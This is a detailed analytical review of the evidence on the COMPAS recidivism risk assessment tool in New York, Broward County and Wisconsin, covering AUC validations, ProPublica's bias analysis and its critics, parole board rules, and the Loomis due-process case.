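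The last two inputs change with time, whatever a person does. A man first arrested at 20 who has six arrests by 30 has an arrest rate of 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6 a year. If he has no more arrests, his rate at 40 is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3 a year. Getting older also lowers his score at every assessment. His forecast therefore improves over the decade even if he stays unemployed and keeps using drugs.

The formula doesn't account for when the arrests happened. A man with six arrests between ages 20 and 22 and none since has a rate of 0.6 at 30, as does a man arrested every two years, most recently last month. The second man is surely the greater risk, and an input such as time since the last arrest would separate them.

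The effect of a new arrest on the rate also fades quickly. With n arrests in T years, one more arrest raises the rate from n/T to (n + 1)/T, and it takes T/n years without an arrest to bring it back down. For the man with six arrests in ten years, a seventh raises the rate from 0.6 to 0.7, and the effect is gone after 20 months without another arrest. The formula also counts time in prison, when a person has little chance of being arrested, so five years in prison without an arrest lowers the rate as much as five years outside without one.

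Some of this drift is accurate, because people offend less as they age and as arrest-free years add up. Lansing describes the arrest rate as a measure of movement away from crime. But it can be updated without an interview, and a lower score after a year of supervision is weak evidence that the supervision worked. A study of reassessment on this scale could find that falling scores precede fewer arrests even if it had measured only the passage of time.

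Criminal involvement can only grow, and age at first arrest never changes. That leaves two inputs a person might improve, and both partly reflect the person's past. The vocational and educational scale counts school expulsions and poor grades as well as current unemployment. The substance abuse scale counts past treatment, so someone whom an officer sends to treatment for the first time may score higher afterward.

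To track change, New York supplemented the recidivism scale with a separate case review form, released in October 2008. The form had the same purpose as Northpointe's Case Supervision Review. Departments were to use it, for example, to decide whether someone was ready to leave intensive supervision after six months. Neither study of probationers tested the form. Lansing had more than one COMPAS assessment for about 10% of cases, but kept only the one closest to the start of probation. Comparing the earlier and later scores in those cases would have been an easy first test of reassessment.

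### Mental health courts in New York City

A smaller study, *Evidence-Based Risk Assessment in a Mental Health Court* (Reich, Picard-Fritsche and colleagues, 2016), tested COMPAS on one of the groups the state had warned about. It used 242 assessments from mental health courts in Brooklyn, the Bronx and Queens. These courts let people with conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder plead guilty and complete supervised treatment, usually for 12 to 18 months, in return for having their charges dismissed or reduced. Northpointe had no part in the study, although the agency that managed cases in two of the courts had already adopted COMPAS.

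The general recidivism scale had an AUC of 0.70 for any new arrest within one year and 0.73 within two. With a sample this size, the margin of error on the two-year figure is about ±0.07. Still, the scale ranked people with serious mental illness about as well as it ranked probationers. The participants' diagnoses did not improve or weaken its predictions.

The risk levels did much worse. COMPAS rated 67% of participants low risk, including 31% in the bottom decile, yet 42% of all participants were arrested again within two years.

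| Risk level | New arrest within two years, probationers outside the city | New arrest within two years, mental health courts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | about 30% |
| Medium | 33% | about 70% |
| High | 54% | about 70% |

Low-risk participants in the city had new arrests almost as often as medium-risk probationers elsewhere in the state. The comparison is rough because the courts used a different version of COMPAS and policing differs in the city. But a judge who relied on the labels would have underestimated the risk at every level, and the medium and high labels indicated the same risk. When Reich and colleagues moved the cut-offs, the AUC for the three levels rose from 0.67 to 0.73. They used data from the same people to choose the new cut-offs, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere.

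They then built a score from five facts in official records: age, any past drug arrest, any past weapons arrest, the number of past traffic arrests, and whether the current charge was a misdemeanour or a felony. Its AUC was 0.79, higher than that of COMPAS. They set the score's weights on half of the sample and tested them on the other half, which guards against the worst overfitting, but they seem to have chosen the candidate facts using the whole sample. COMPAS was also at a disadvantage because New York's records often lacked the juvenile arrests that some of its questions cover.

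The earlier Californian study by Zhang and colleagues found that a model with four facts from the record predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did. Reich and colleagues describe that study as showing that COMPAS outperformed such facts, but its findings agree with their own.

After accounting for the five-fact score, only one of the 11 COMPAS scales that Reich and colleagues included improved the prediction. That scale, socialization failure, covers parents' arrests and drug use, trouble at school and early delinquency. Each extra point was associated with about 25% higher odds of a new arrest. The interview was useful here because court records don't contain most of this information. But the information concerns a person's childhood, so neither treatment nor a second interview can change it.

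By contrast, 54% of participants scored high for criminal thinking, a common target of treatment, but their scores on this scale were not linked to new arrests. Reich and colleagues suggest that the courts' treatment may have removed the risk, though they had no untreated group to test this.

### From probation to the parole board

From 1 March 2012, everyone paroled from a New York state prison was to have a COMPAS Reentry assessment, according to the blog Rethinking Reentry (2012). Before then, parole officers supervised people in much the same way regardless of risk until they got to know them. The older risk assessment did not cover attitudes, so someone who had changed in prison usually kept the same rating.

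The results from probation don't carry over to COMPAS Reentry, because it has different questions and the people who answer them have been away from jobs, neighbourhoods and old friends for years. The main New York evidence on parolees is Northpointe's own pilot, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with 553 people and produced AUCs of 0.65 to 0.73. The AUC for violence was 0.73, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way if one in ten people had a new arrest for violence. As in New Jersey, the pilot had no outcomes for people the parole board refused to release.

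Age matters more before the parole board than at probation intake, because many people who come before the board have served long sentences. Release Aging People in Prison, a campaign group, cites Lansing's finding that COMPAS overstated risk for people from their mid-forties on. The group describes the finding as being about older people in prison, but Lansing studied probationers. COMPAS Reentry would need its own test to show whether it also overstates risk at those ages.

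### What the board must do with a score

A 2011 amendment to New York's Executive Law requires the Board of Parole to have written procedures that incorporate "risk and needs principles" in its release decisions. The law doesn't name COMPAS or specify how much weight the board must give a score. Bruce Freeman's *New York Appellate Digest* reports that an appeals court ordered a new hearing for a prisoner because the board had not used the required procedure.

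The parole board could use COMPAS and still give it little weight. In *Matter of Linares* (2015), the prisoner's lawyer argued before the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, that the board let its members use COMPAS in any way they wished.

The board's regulation, revised in September 2017, is stricter. The board must be guided by scores from a "periodically validated" instrument when the prison system has prepared them. If a denial of release departs from the scores, the board must name the scale and give a reason specific to that person. Requiring repeated validation is sensible, and Northpointe's pilot was already about nine years old when the rule took effect.

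Prisoners have used the rule to challenge parole denials. A man serving 25 years to life for murder appealed on the ground that the board had ignored COMPAS or departed from it. The board's appeals unit recommended vacating the denial, and the board did so (New York State Board of Parole, *Administrative Appeal Decision*, 2021). A month earlier, the Supreme Court of the State of New York (2021), a trial court despite its name, had ruled for another parole applicant in a case that also raised the use of COMPAS.

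People with low COMPAS scores are often denied parole. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* reviewed 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in denial. In 85% of them, the person had low scores for both violence and arrest. Vera says its sample is not representative, and the sample excludes hearings that ended in release, so the review can't show how much a low score helps. The board must also consider whether release would be compatible with the welfare of society and whether it would make light of the crime. A member can therefore accept a low score as accurate and still vote against release.

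The New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016 despite his almost spotless record of rehabilitation. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (*The New York Times*, 2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler attributes the decision to a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found that one of the answers behind the score was wrong. Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, so he could not show how much the error mattered, and he failed to get it corrected. He returned to the board in 2017 with the same score, argued for release in spite of it, and was granted parole.

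Accuracy studies can't settle a dispute like this one, because a mistake on one person's form would barely change the AUC. Rodríguez needed to know what his score would have been with the other answer. Anyone with access to the software could have changed the answer and recalculated the score without revealing the weights.

The state itself may not have the equation. DCJS replied to the records request that it held no algorithm or code for COMPAS, although its probation office had helped to develop the New York version. The parole form belongs to another agency, the corrections department. In 2023 the Fordham law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the secrecy around COMPAS Reentry. She argued in a newspaper commentary, summarised by Fordham Law School (2023), that the board should not be able to outsource its decisions to the algorithm.

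## Broward County, Florida: a jail's COMPAS scores re-examined by outsiders

One of the few public files of COMPAS scores comes from Broward County, Florida. The sheriff's office there scored people soon after arrest, before conviction. Northpointe had built its recidivism scales on people at probation intake or awaiting sentence, so researchers can use the county's data to test whether the scores still predict recidivism earlier in a case.

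### Scores taken overnight in the jail

The sheriff's office began using COMPAS in May 2008 for pretrial services, probation, and a division that handles day reporting and reentry. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010), Blomberg, Bales and colleagues at Florida State University tested the pretrial scores for the sheriff. They had no tie to Northpointe.

About 16 staff interviewed people in the main jail in four rounds a day, including one at 2:30 a.m. and one at 4:00 a.m. Each assessment took about 20 minutes, including a search of criminal and driving records. Staff filled in eight scales, and the software returned scores from 1 to 10 for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. Staff did not score people who refused, many of those with severe medical or mental health problems, or people likely to post a small bond within hours. People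 who have just been arrested may suspect that their answers affect their release, so those answers are probably less reliable than answers given in a probation office.

The judge received the scores at the first hearing, but Blomberg and colleagues could not tell how much weight he gave them. The scores also guided supervision after release. People with a combined score of 1 to 5 had a weekly phone call and a visit every other month, while those with 8 to 10 were recommended for electronic monitoring. The scores could therefore affect the outcomes they were meant to predict, since monitoring may deter some people from offending and expose offenses by others.

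### The 2010 validation

Blomberg and colleagues matched 2009 COMPAS scores to jail records for 5,575 people whom the court had released before trial. They counted new arrests for any offence, new arrests for violence, and missed court dates over periods of one to 12 months. Of the 2,518 people with a full year of results, 29.6% had a new arrest.

| Group | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
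| Everyone | 18.1% | 38.4% | 61.0% |
| Men | 19.5% | 42.2% | 62.1% |
| Women | 11.2% | 19.6% | 51.3% |
| White | 18.8% | 38.7% | 58.5% |
| Black | 18.2% | 38.9% | 62.7% |
| Aged 18–23 | 20.8% | 37.1% | 64.7% |
| Aged 24–29 | 15.6% | 37.9% | 62.9% |
| Aged 30–39 | 17.0% | 38.5% | 48.4% |
| Aged 40 and over | 20.4% | 49.2% | 65.6% |
| Booked for violence | 12.1% | 28.9% | 56.8% |
| Booked for drugs | 25.3% | 46.6% | 61.6% |

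The study reports no AUCs, but its counts for the whole group imply an AUC of about 0.69 for the three risk labels. The ten-point scores would probably do slightly better. This is close to the 0.71 for New York probationers, so accuracy carried over to the pretrial stage fairly well.

Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS risk label had new arrests at almost the same rate, but medium-risk women had new arrests about as often as low-risk men. The sheriff's office used a version of COMPAS that was not calibrated separately for women.

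A judge deciding on release mainly needs to know what will happen before the trial, which may be only a few months away. Within three months, 27.2% of the high-risk group had a new arrest, compared with 6.5% of the low-risk group. Nearly three in four people in the high-risk group had no new arrest in that time.

The score for missing court was much weaker. Within a year, 11.7% of the low-risk group, 18.0% of the medium-risk group and 17.2% of the high-risk group missed a hearing, which implies an AUC of about 0.55. This is a serious weakness because whether a defendant will return to court is one of the two main questions at a release hearing. Elsewhere the study puts the overall rate of missed hearings at 62%, which can't be reconciled with these figures.

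The violence results are also inconsistent. The main table shows that 3.0% of the low-risk group had a new violent arrest within a year, but the breakdown by age gives between 4.7% and 5.5% for every age group. The overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every age group. The main table also implies about 107 violent arrests in total, while the study's summary gives 170. If the main table is right, the AUC for violence was about 0.62, but that figure isn't reliable without the original data.

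Blomberg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that COMPAS had "high levels of accuracy" for all three outcomes. Their evidence supports a weaker claim of accuracy for new arrests in general. For missed hearings, they had recommended further study, with possible changes to the questions or the scale.

### ProPublica's analysis

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation arguing that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They then matched these people by name and date of birth to court records through April 2016. They counted new offences that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests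 for missing court.

The reporters had two full years of records for 7,214 people. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Everyone | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New offence within two years | 45% | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 61% | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 32% | 45% | 23% |
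| Reoffenders scored low | 37% | 28% | 48% |

Of the people with a medium or high score for reoffending, 61% reoffended. For violence, the figure was 20%. The base rate is a fairer comparison than the coin flip ProPublica's news article used for the 61% figure. If the sheriff's office had picked people at random, 45% would have reoffended and about 11% would have done so violently. Choosing people by score therefore raised the hit rate by about a third for any offence and by three-quarters for violence, though most people with a medium or high violence score did not go on to commit a violent offence.

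ProPublica also measured concordance (Harrell's C, interpreted like an AUC) and found 0.664 for the ten-point recidivism score, 0.636 for the three labels and 0.651 for the violence score. Northpointe's own study of New York probationers had reported 0.68. In that study, high-risk people reoffended at 5.6 times the rate of low-risk people, compared with 3.5 times in Broward. Some of the gap between the studies may be an allegiance effect, but they also covered different people at different stages of their cases.

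Like the 2010 validation, ProPublica found that the labels overstated women's risk compared with men's. Over two years, 47.5% of high-risk women and 61.2% of high-risk men reoffended. Chance is unlikely to explain the same result in two separate samples.

### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and ProPublica responded point by point. ProPublica conceded that four people among 10,985 had overlapping time intervals in the violence data, which was too few to matter. It also conceded that the concordance was lower in the larger sample than in the group with complete records, but defended using as many people as possible.

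The second concession helps to explain why Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), found higher accuracy in the same data. They kept 5,278 black and white defendants with two years of records and got an AUC of 0.71 overall, 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants. For violence, the AUC was 0.71 overall, 0.68 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants. The wider sample included people with shorter follow-up, and a concordance also depends on how soon each person reoffends, so the numbers measure slightly different things. Lowenkamp was independent of Northpointe but not of risk assessment, since he worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, which have their own risk instrument.

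Flores and colleagues also objected, fairly, that ProPublica had merged medium and high scores. In their sample, 32% of low-risk, 55% of medium-risk and 75% of high-risk defendants had a new arrest, so the 61% figure combines two groups with very different rearrest rates. But counting only high scores misses most reoffenders, including 80% of the white ones and 62% of the black ones.

Flores and colleagues also object, less convincingly, to testing COMPAS on pretrial defendants at all. They say the recidivism scales were meant for people under supervision after conviction, and that using the wrong population was enough to discredit the study. But the sheriff's office scored people before trial, so they were the right people to test the scores on. The AUC of 0.71 that Flores and colleagues found also suggests that the scales ranked these defendants about as well as they ranked probationers.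 Blomberg and colleagues had pointed out in 2010 that no published research supported the pretrial use, a criticism for the county and its vendor to answer.

The dispute over race turned mostly on which kind of equality to expect. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues stressed that a given score implied roughly the same chance of a new arrest for black and white defendants. ProPublica stressed that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score, and three times as likely to get a high one (16% against 5%). Both observations are correct. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, summarises a proof by Chouldechova that a classifier can't equalise both the accuracy of its labels and its error rates when base rates differ. The earlier formula for the positive predictive value (PPV), with b as the base rate and s and f as the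 shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders flagged, can be rearranged to show why:

f = s × b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If COMPAS had flagged 72% of reoffenders in both groups, and 63% of the people it flagged in each group had reoffended, it would still have wrongly flagged 45% of black non-reoffenders and 27% of white ones, because the groups' reoffending rates in Broward differed. The gap ProPublica found was larger, at 45% to 23%, because COMPAS also flagged a smaller share of white reoffenders. Any reasonably accurate score would produce some gap of this kind, including one based only on age, as Rudin and colleagues show. The gap can still do harm, since people wrongly flagged may face jail or closer supervision. But a county that wants equal error rates has to accept that the same label will imply different likelihoods of reoffending for different groups, and further analysis of the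 scores can't settle whether it should.

### Untrained people and a two-factor rule

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used ProPublica's data to test whether COMPAS predicts better than much simpler methods (*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, 2018). They found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. People with no training in criminal justice did about as well, and so did a formula that used only age and the number of past offences.

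ProPublica's table gives the same 65%, since the medium-or-high flag was right for 4,716 of the 7,214 people. Flagging nobody would have been right for 55%. COMPAS was therefore about ten percentage points more accurate than flagging nobody, and a prediction using two facts available at booking was about as accurate as COMPAS.

equivant replied that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described the COMPAS risk model as using 137 inputs, when it uses six. That is correct, but some of the six are scales built from several questions. Rudin and colleagues count 26 questions across criminal involvement, substance abuse and vocational/educational problems. If COMPAS needs only six inputs, it is less surprising that two predict as well, but harder to see what buyers gain from the longer form.

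equivant also suspected that the two-factor rule had been tested on the data used to build it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. With only two inputs the exaggeration is probably tiny, as it was for the four-factor model that had already matched COMPAS among California parolees.

equivant's other answer, that COMPAS had met the 0.70 standard for AUCs, misses the main point of the study. An AUC of 0.70 can be respectable and still not justify the cost of the instrument, if age and a count of past offences reach the same level. In 2009 Broward's staff completed 9,408 assessments, or about 3,100 hours of work at 20 minutes each. The needs scales might have justified that time elsewhere, but the pretrial office used COMPAS only to assess risk.

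### Secret weights and scoring errors

Rudin and colleagues argue that the debate about fairness distracted from a more basic problem, that nobody outside the company can check a score. Their reconstruction of how COMPAS treats age shows how secrecy can mislead researchers as well as defendants. By their estimate, the violence score falls by about 0.2 points for each year of age up to 22, then by 0.07 a year until the mid-thirties, and more slowly after that. Two people with the same answers and a first arrest, one aged 18 and the other 21, would have raw scores about 0.6 apart, enough to put the younger in decile 8 (high) and the older in decile 6 (medium) of Northpointe's composite norm group.

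ProPublica's reporters fitted a regression and found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues argue that the regression handled age wrongly, so differences in age could have shown up as differences in race. They describe ProPublica's age term as linear, but the published model used three age bands. Bands have a similar flaw, because "under 25" treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike and COMPAS does not.

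After removing their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that race added little to predictions of a person's raw score. Including race in their best model lowered the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. But an error of 0.5 spans more than two deciles in the middle of the scale, so most of the remaining variation was unexplained. Their data included no answers about work, schooling or drugs, and those answers could well differ by race. So neither the 45% figure nor the claim that COMPAS depends only weakly on race has been proven.

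Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious records who had the lowest possible scores. One man with a violence score of 1 had a history that included cocaine trafficking and battery of a pregnant woman. Since past offences can only raise the score, the researchers conclude that the software must have received wrong or incomplete information in such cases.

Some of the strange cases could also be errors by the journalists rather than by jail staff. ProPublica checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% had a wrong match between a person's score and court record. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people would have someone else's history attached to their score, or lack part of their own. Northpointe could settle the question by recalculating the scores from the original forms, but outsiders can't.

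Data-entry errors are likely in any case. If 1% of answers were wrong, a 137-question COMPAS form would contain 1.4 errors on average and a quarter of forms would have none, so Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that this rate could put several wrong answers on almost every form. About 23% of forms would have at least one error in the 26 questions behind the general risk score, though many of these errors would be too small to change the label. Publishing the weights would not prevent such mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian case in which staff mistyped a criminal history into a simple tool, and the defendant killed a bystander after release. But with published weights, a defence lawyer can find an error and show how much it mattered. Courts have since had to rule on whether defendants are entitled to do this.

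### Whether COMPAS does more than flag young defendants

Since age has so much influence on the score, Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether COMPAS predicts rearrest any better than it predicts being under 25. The COMPAS decile had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for being under 25, so it identified people under 25 almost as well as it identified people who would be rearrested. Age is a legitimate factor in a forecast, but a county can learn a person's age without an interview.

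Coston's formal test converts the score into a probability of rearrest and a separate probability of being under 25, then compares the prediction errors for each person. The test did not establish that COMPAS predicted rearrest better than it predicted being under 25 (p close to 1). The result also fell just short of significance when Coston replaced age with race (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). Coston calls both results inconclusive, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

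The age result is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because rarer outcomes are easier to predict with small errors. If a quarter of defendants are under 25, a forecast of 25% for everyone has an average squared error of 0.19. If 45% reoffend, a forecast of 45% for everyone has an error of 0.25. A useless score would therefore appear to predict youth better than rearrest, and converting scores into probabilities does not remove that advantage. The comparison with race is fairer, since about half of the defendants were black and almost half reoffended.

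The 2010 validation made a more direct check by comparing people of similar ages. Among defendants aged 18 to 23, 21% of the low-risk group and 65% of the high-risk group had a new arrest within a year. The gap was about as wide among people aged 40 and over. Age therefore accounted for only part of COMPAS's predictive power in Broward, and the success of the two-factor rule suggests that most of the rest came from the criminal record.

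### Why violence flags are so often wrong

Pollanen uses the data to ask how good an instrument would have to be for at least half of its violence flags to be right. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, the share of violent reoffenders flagged divided by the share of other people flagged. Multiplying the base-rate odds of violent reoffending by this ratio gives the odds that a flag is right.

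Pollanen counts only high scores as flags and finds that COMPAS flagged 39.6% of violent reoffenders in Broward and 9.2% of everyone else, a ratio of 4.3. Violent reoffenders made up 17.3% of that file (the base rate), so 47% of the flags were correct. ProPublica's figure was 20%, because it also counted medium scores as flags and its table had a lower base rate, about 11%. Applying Pollanen's ratio to that lower base rate gives about 36%, so the cut-off accounts for more of the difference than the base rate does.

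Violence is usually rarer before trial than in either table. Pollanen puts the rate of new arrests for violent felonies at 2% to 5% in most places.

| Base rate of violence | Flags that would be right at a ratio of 4.3 | Ratio needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 47% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 18% | 19 |
| 3% | 12% | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 |

At a base rate of 3%, a jail would detain between eight and nine flagged people for each one who would have committed a violent offence. Rescaling the scores to match observed rates would not help, because it would not change their order. A stricter cut-off might raise the share of flagged people who would have committed a violent offence, but it would flag fewer people and miss more of those who would have committed one.

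The projections assume that the ratio from Broward applies elsewhere and to a narrower definition of violence, an assumption Pollanen could not test. The 2010 validation offers some support. Its main violence table implies a ratio of about 3.2, and only 12.5% of the people rated at high risk of violence had a violent arrest within a year. The arithmetic is hard to dispute in any case, and it applies to the LSI-R and human judgement as much as to COMPAS.

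Pollanen's second argument is that heavy policing can make flags less accurate. If officers stop and arrest people more often in one neighbourhood, residents who would never commit violence accumulate arrests that raise their scores. In a worked example with equal offending and equal detection of violent people, flags are right 64% of the time in the lightly policed group and 11% in the heavily policed one. Pollanen chose those numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't estimate its size. In Broward, black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the rate of false violence flags. That fits the argument, but black defendants also had a higher rate of recorded violence, which would raise their rate of false flags even if policing were equal.

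### One county, used again and again

Flores, Dressel and Farid, Rudin, Coston and Pollanen all used the data ProPublica assembled. Their results agree partly because they share the same people, follow-up and matching errors, so together they amount to one test of COMPAS with several interpretations. The 2010 validation, a separate test, found about the same accuracy for new arrests. Two tests from one jail are a narrow basis for claims about the whole country.

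The scores are also old. Staff produced them in 2013 and 2014, before equivant released the shorter COMPAS-R. Since then, the older scales may have lost accuracy, as Washington's records-only tool did, or changes in policing may have affected the base rates.

Both tests leave out the people whom judges kept in jail, which probably lowers the AUCs, as the parole board's choices probably did in New Jersey. The effect is hard to correct for because the judges saw the scores before deciding.

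Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, and this matters more in a dispute about race. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, equal arrest rates at a given score would mean that black defendants offended less than white defendants with the same score. ProPublica also took its criminal records from the county clerk, so it would have missed charges filed in neighbouring Miami-Dade or Palm Beach.

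None of these studies tests whether a second score predicts better than the first. The records ProPublica obtained could, however, have shown whether COMPAS predicts equally well before trial and after sentence, in the same county and against the same court records. ProPublica excluded the scores of nearly 7,000 people assessed on probation, on parole or at other stages, because the county mainly used COMPAS before trial. Flores and colleagues criticised that decision but also analysed only the pretrial scores.

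## Wisconsin: the same instrument from arrest to release, and the courts' limits on it

Wisconsin uses COMPAS scores to inform decisions from a person's arrest to the end of their supervision, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* page. The department chose COMPAS in 2010 and launched it statewide in 2012. That year Jared Hoy, a corrections official who now runs the department, called the system a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which staff could use the scores at every decision point (Murphy, 2017, *State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test*).

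COMPAS replaced an older risk form, the DOC 502. Eisenberg, Bryl and Fabelo (2009), in *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*, tested that form on Wisconsin's population for the Council of State Governments Justice Center, 25 years after its previous validation. A year later the Department of Corrections chose COMPAS, which nobody had tested on people in Wisconsin.

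### One product at five stages

"There is no singular COMPAS assessment," according to a primer that the department's reentry director attached to a memo for legislators, *Responses to Study Committee's Questions* (Jackson, 2016). Northpointe supplies different forms for different decisions. The table combines information from the memo and the department's later reports.

| Stage | Form or scale | Who completes it | When | What it informs |
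|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trial | Pretrial risk scale | Staff in counties that choose to use it | After arrest | Bail, or release on a signature |
| Sentencing | Core | Department staff, and staff in some counties | Before the judge passes sentence | The presentence report |
| Prison | Core | Department staff | Within eight weeks of admission | Programme places, case plan, custody reviews |
| Release | Reentry form | Department staff | Before the person leaves | Release planning |
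| Supervision | Core, then a short review | Supervising agent | At intake, and after major changes | Level of supervision, responses to violations |

Core has three parts. Staff with two days of training copy the person's record from a state criminal history report and interview the person. The person then answers multiple-choice questions on paper. A legislator who took the assessment in August 2016 needed two hours, about twice the vendor's estimate.

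Staff also reassess people after a violation or a significant change in their legal situation or personal life, according to minutes of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Council on Offender Reentry Meeting* (2017). They completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the department's *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The software cost $1.16 million that year, or about $40 per assessment excluding staff time, though the licence also covers case management.

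In prison, the score affects who gets treatment. In 2016, residential drug treatment had room for about 1,728 people a year, and 10,682 were on the waiting list. The department ranks people on its lists by risk level and release date, and puts high- and moderate-risk people ahead of low-risk ones. Of the 7,330 low-risk people in prison that July, 2,734 had at least one unmet programme need.

This order could also affect how long people stay in prison. Some prisoners can leave early by finishing the Earned Release Program, a course of drug treatment that also covers work and family life. In the year to June 2016, 56 parole-eligible prisoners left an average of 252 days before their mandatory release date because they had finished this or a similar program. Another 5,572 people met the criteria for Earned Release, but only 617 were enrolled. If the same order applies to Earned Release places,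 a low risk score could delay the treatment that leads to early release.

Wisconsin's prisons also use COMPAS in custody reviews, though perhaps less than they used to. They developed separate custody instruments in 2023, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *DOC releases expert report identifying agency successes, strategies to improve evidence-based approach* (2025).

### The 2022 revision

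In August 2022 the Wisconsin Department of Corrections replaced COMPAS Core with COMPAS-R Core. The new form is 37% shorter and has no violence scale, and its general recidivism score is a simple sum that staff can work out by hand, according to the department's *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2023).

The department also replaced the Case Supervision Review with a Supervision Level Review, which agents use to decide whether to raise or lower someone's level of supervision based on recent changes in the needs that COMPAS-R identified. A person who finds work and stops using drugs can get lighter supervision, whereas in Washington State the official risk level stays the same until the person's criminal record changes. Wisconsin's rule is sound only if people whose needs have fallen reoffend less than people with the same first score whose needs haven't. The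 department has the records to check this, but its annual reports don't include that comparison.

Scores from before the switch are a poor baseline for later ones. Someone scored in 2021 and again in 2023 answered different questions, and the software combined the answers differently, so a lower risk level might reflect the new form rather than a change in the person.

### Different people, outcomes and periods

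The pretrial scale, which Northpointe built in 2009 and 2010 on its sample of 2,831 released defendants in Kent County, Michigan, shows how far the stages differ. The company started with 38 candidate variables from the full COMPAS assessment. The second version of the scale, which leaves out age, uses eight, according to Stanford Law School:

- pending charges
- the type of the most serious current charge
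- past jail sentences of more than 30 days
- missed court dates
- arrests while on pretrial release
- history of drug abuse
- time living in the community
- employment or schooling

The first two describe the current case, which the violence scale does not use. The scale had an AUC of 0.69 on the defendants whose records Northpointe used to set its weights, and 0.67 after Northpointe corrected for testing it on the same people.

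Northpointe counted a defendant as a failure if they missed a court date or had a new felony arrest. Jackson describes the pretrial score only as the likelihood of missing court and doesn't say which version Wisconsin's counties use. If they use the Kent County scale or its predecessor, a judge who relies on that description will misread the score. A defendant who never misses court but is likely to be rearrested can get the same high score as one who often forgets court dates, but a text reminder would help only the second.

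Northpointe's researchers warned that the results might not generalise to other places or other types of defendant. They advised any new jurisdiction to set and test its own deciles and cut-offs. As of 2019, the company knew of no published study of the second version by outside researchers.

The forecast period becomes a problem after conviction. Jackson says that COMPAS indicates how likely someone is to reoffend within two years of the assessment. A judge who sends a man to prison for six years can't use a forecast that covers only the next two years, and the assessment at prison intake has the same problem. The 2023 report avoids this by describing the risk as covering three years "in the community". But the answers about jobs, friends and housing may be years old by the time that period begins, which is a good reason to assess people again before release.

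The outcome matters as much as the period. The department publishes three measures of recidivism for people who leave its prisons:

| Follow-up | New arrest | New conviction | Return to prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year (released July 2022–June 2023) | 29.8% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Two years (released July 2021–June 2022) | 43.7% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| Three years (released July 2020–June 2021) | 52.8% | 36.7% | 33.1% |

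Suppose a tool flags half of the people who reoffend and a quarter of those who don't, whichever measure of recidivism the department uses. Its positive predictive value is then 2b/(1 + b), where b is the base rate. Of the people flagged, 69% would be arrested again within three years, but only 25% would return to prison within one. A real tool would not perform equally well on every measure, but the difference in base rates alone is enough to make the meaning of "high risk" depend heavily on the measure.

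The people assessed in prison and in the community also differ. In the department's *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, 40% of the prison sample was black, compared with 21% of the community sample, and the prisoners were typically about three years older. A good result for Wisconsin's probationers would be some evidence about its prisoners, but it wouldn't show that the scores are equally accurate for prisoners or that each risk label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

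### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS scores rating him high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent). The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment.

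Loomis argued that the judge's use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways:

- **Accuracy.** A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the score because Northpointe kept the weights secret.
- **Individual treatment.** A defendant has a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS bases its forecast on how groups of similar people behaved.
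- **Sex.** COMPAS takes sex into account, so the judge had improperly sentenced him partly for being a man.

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record behind the score and dispute any errors. Checking the answers would not have helped Glenn Rodríguez in New York, who found a wrong answer on his form but could not show how much it affected his score.

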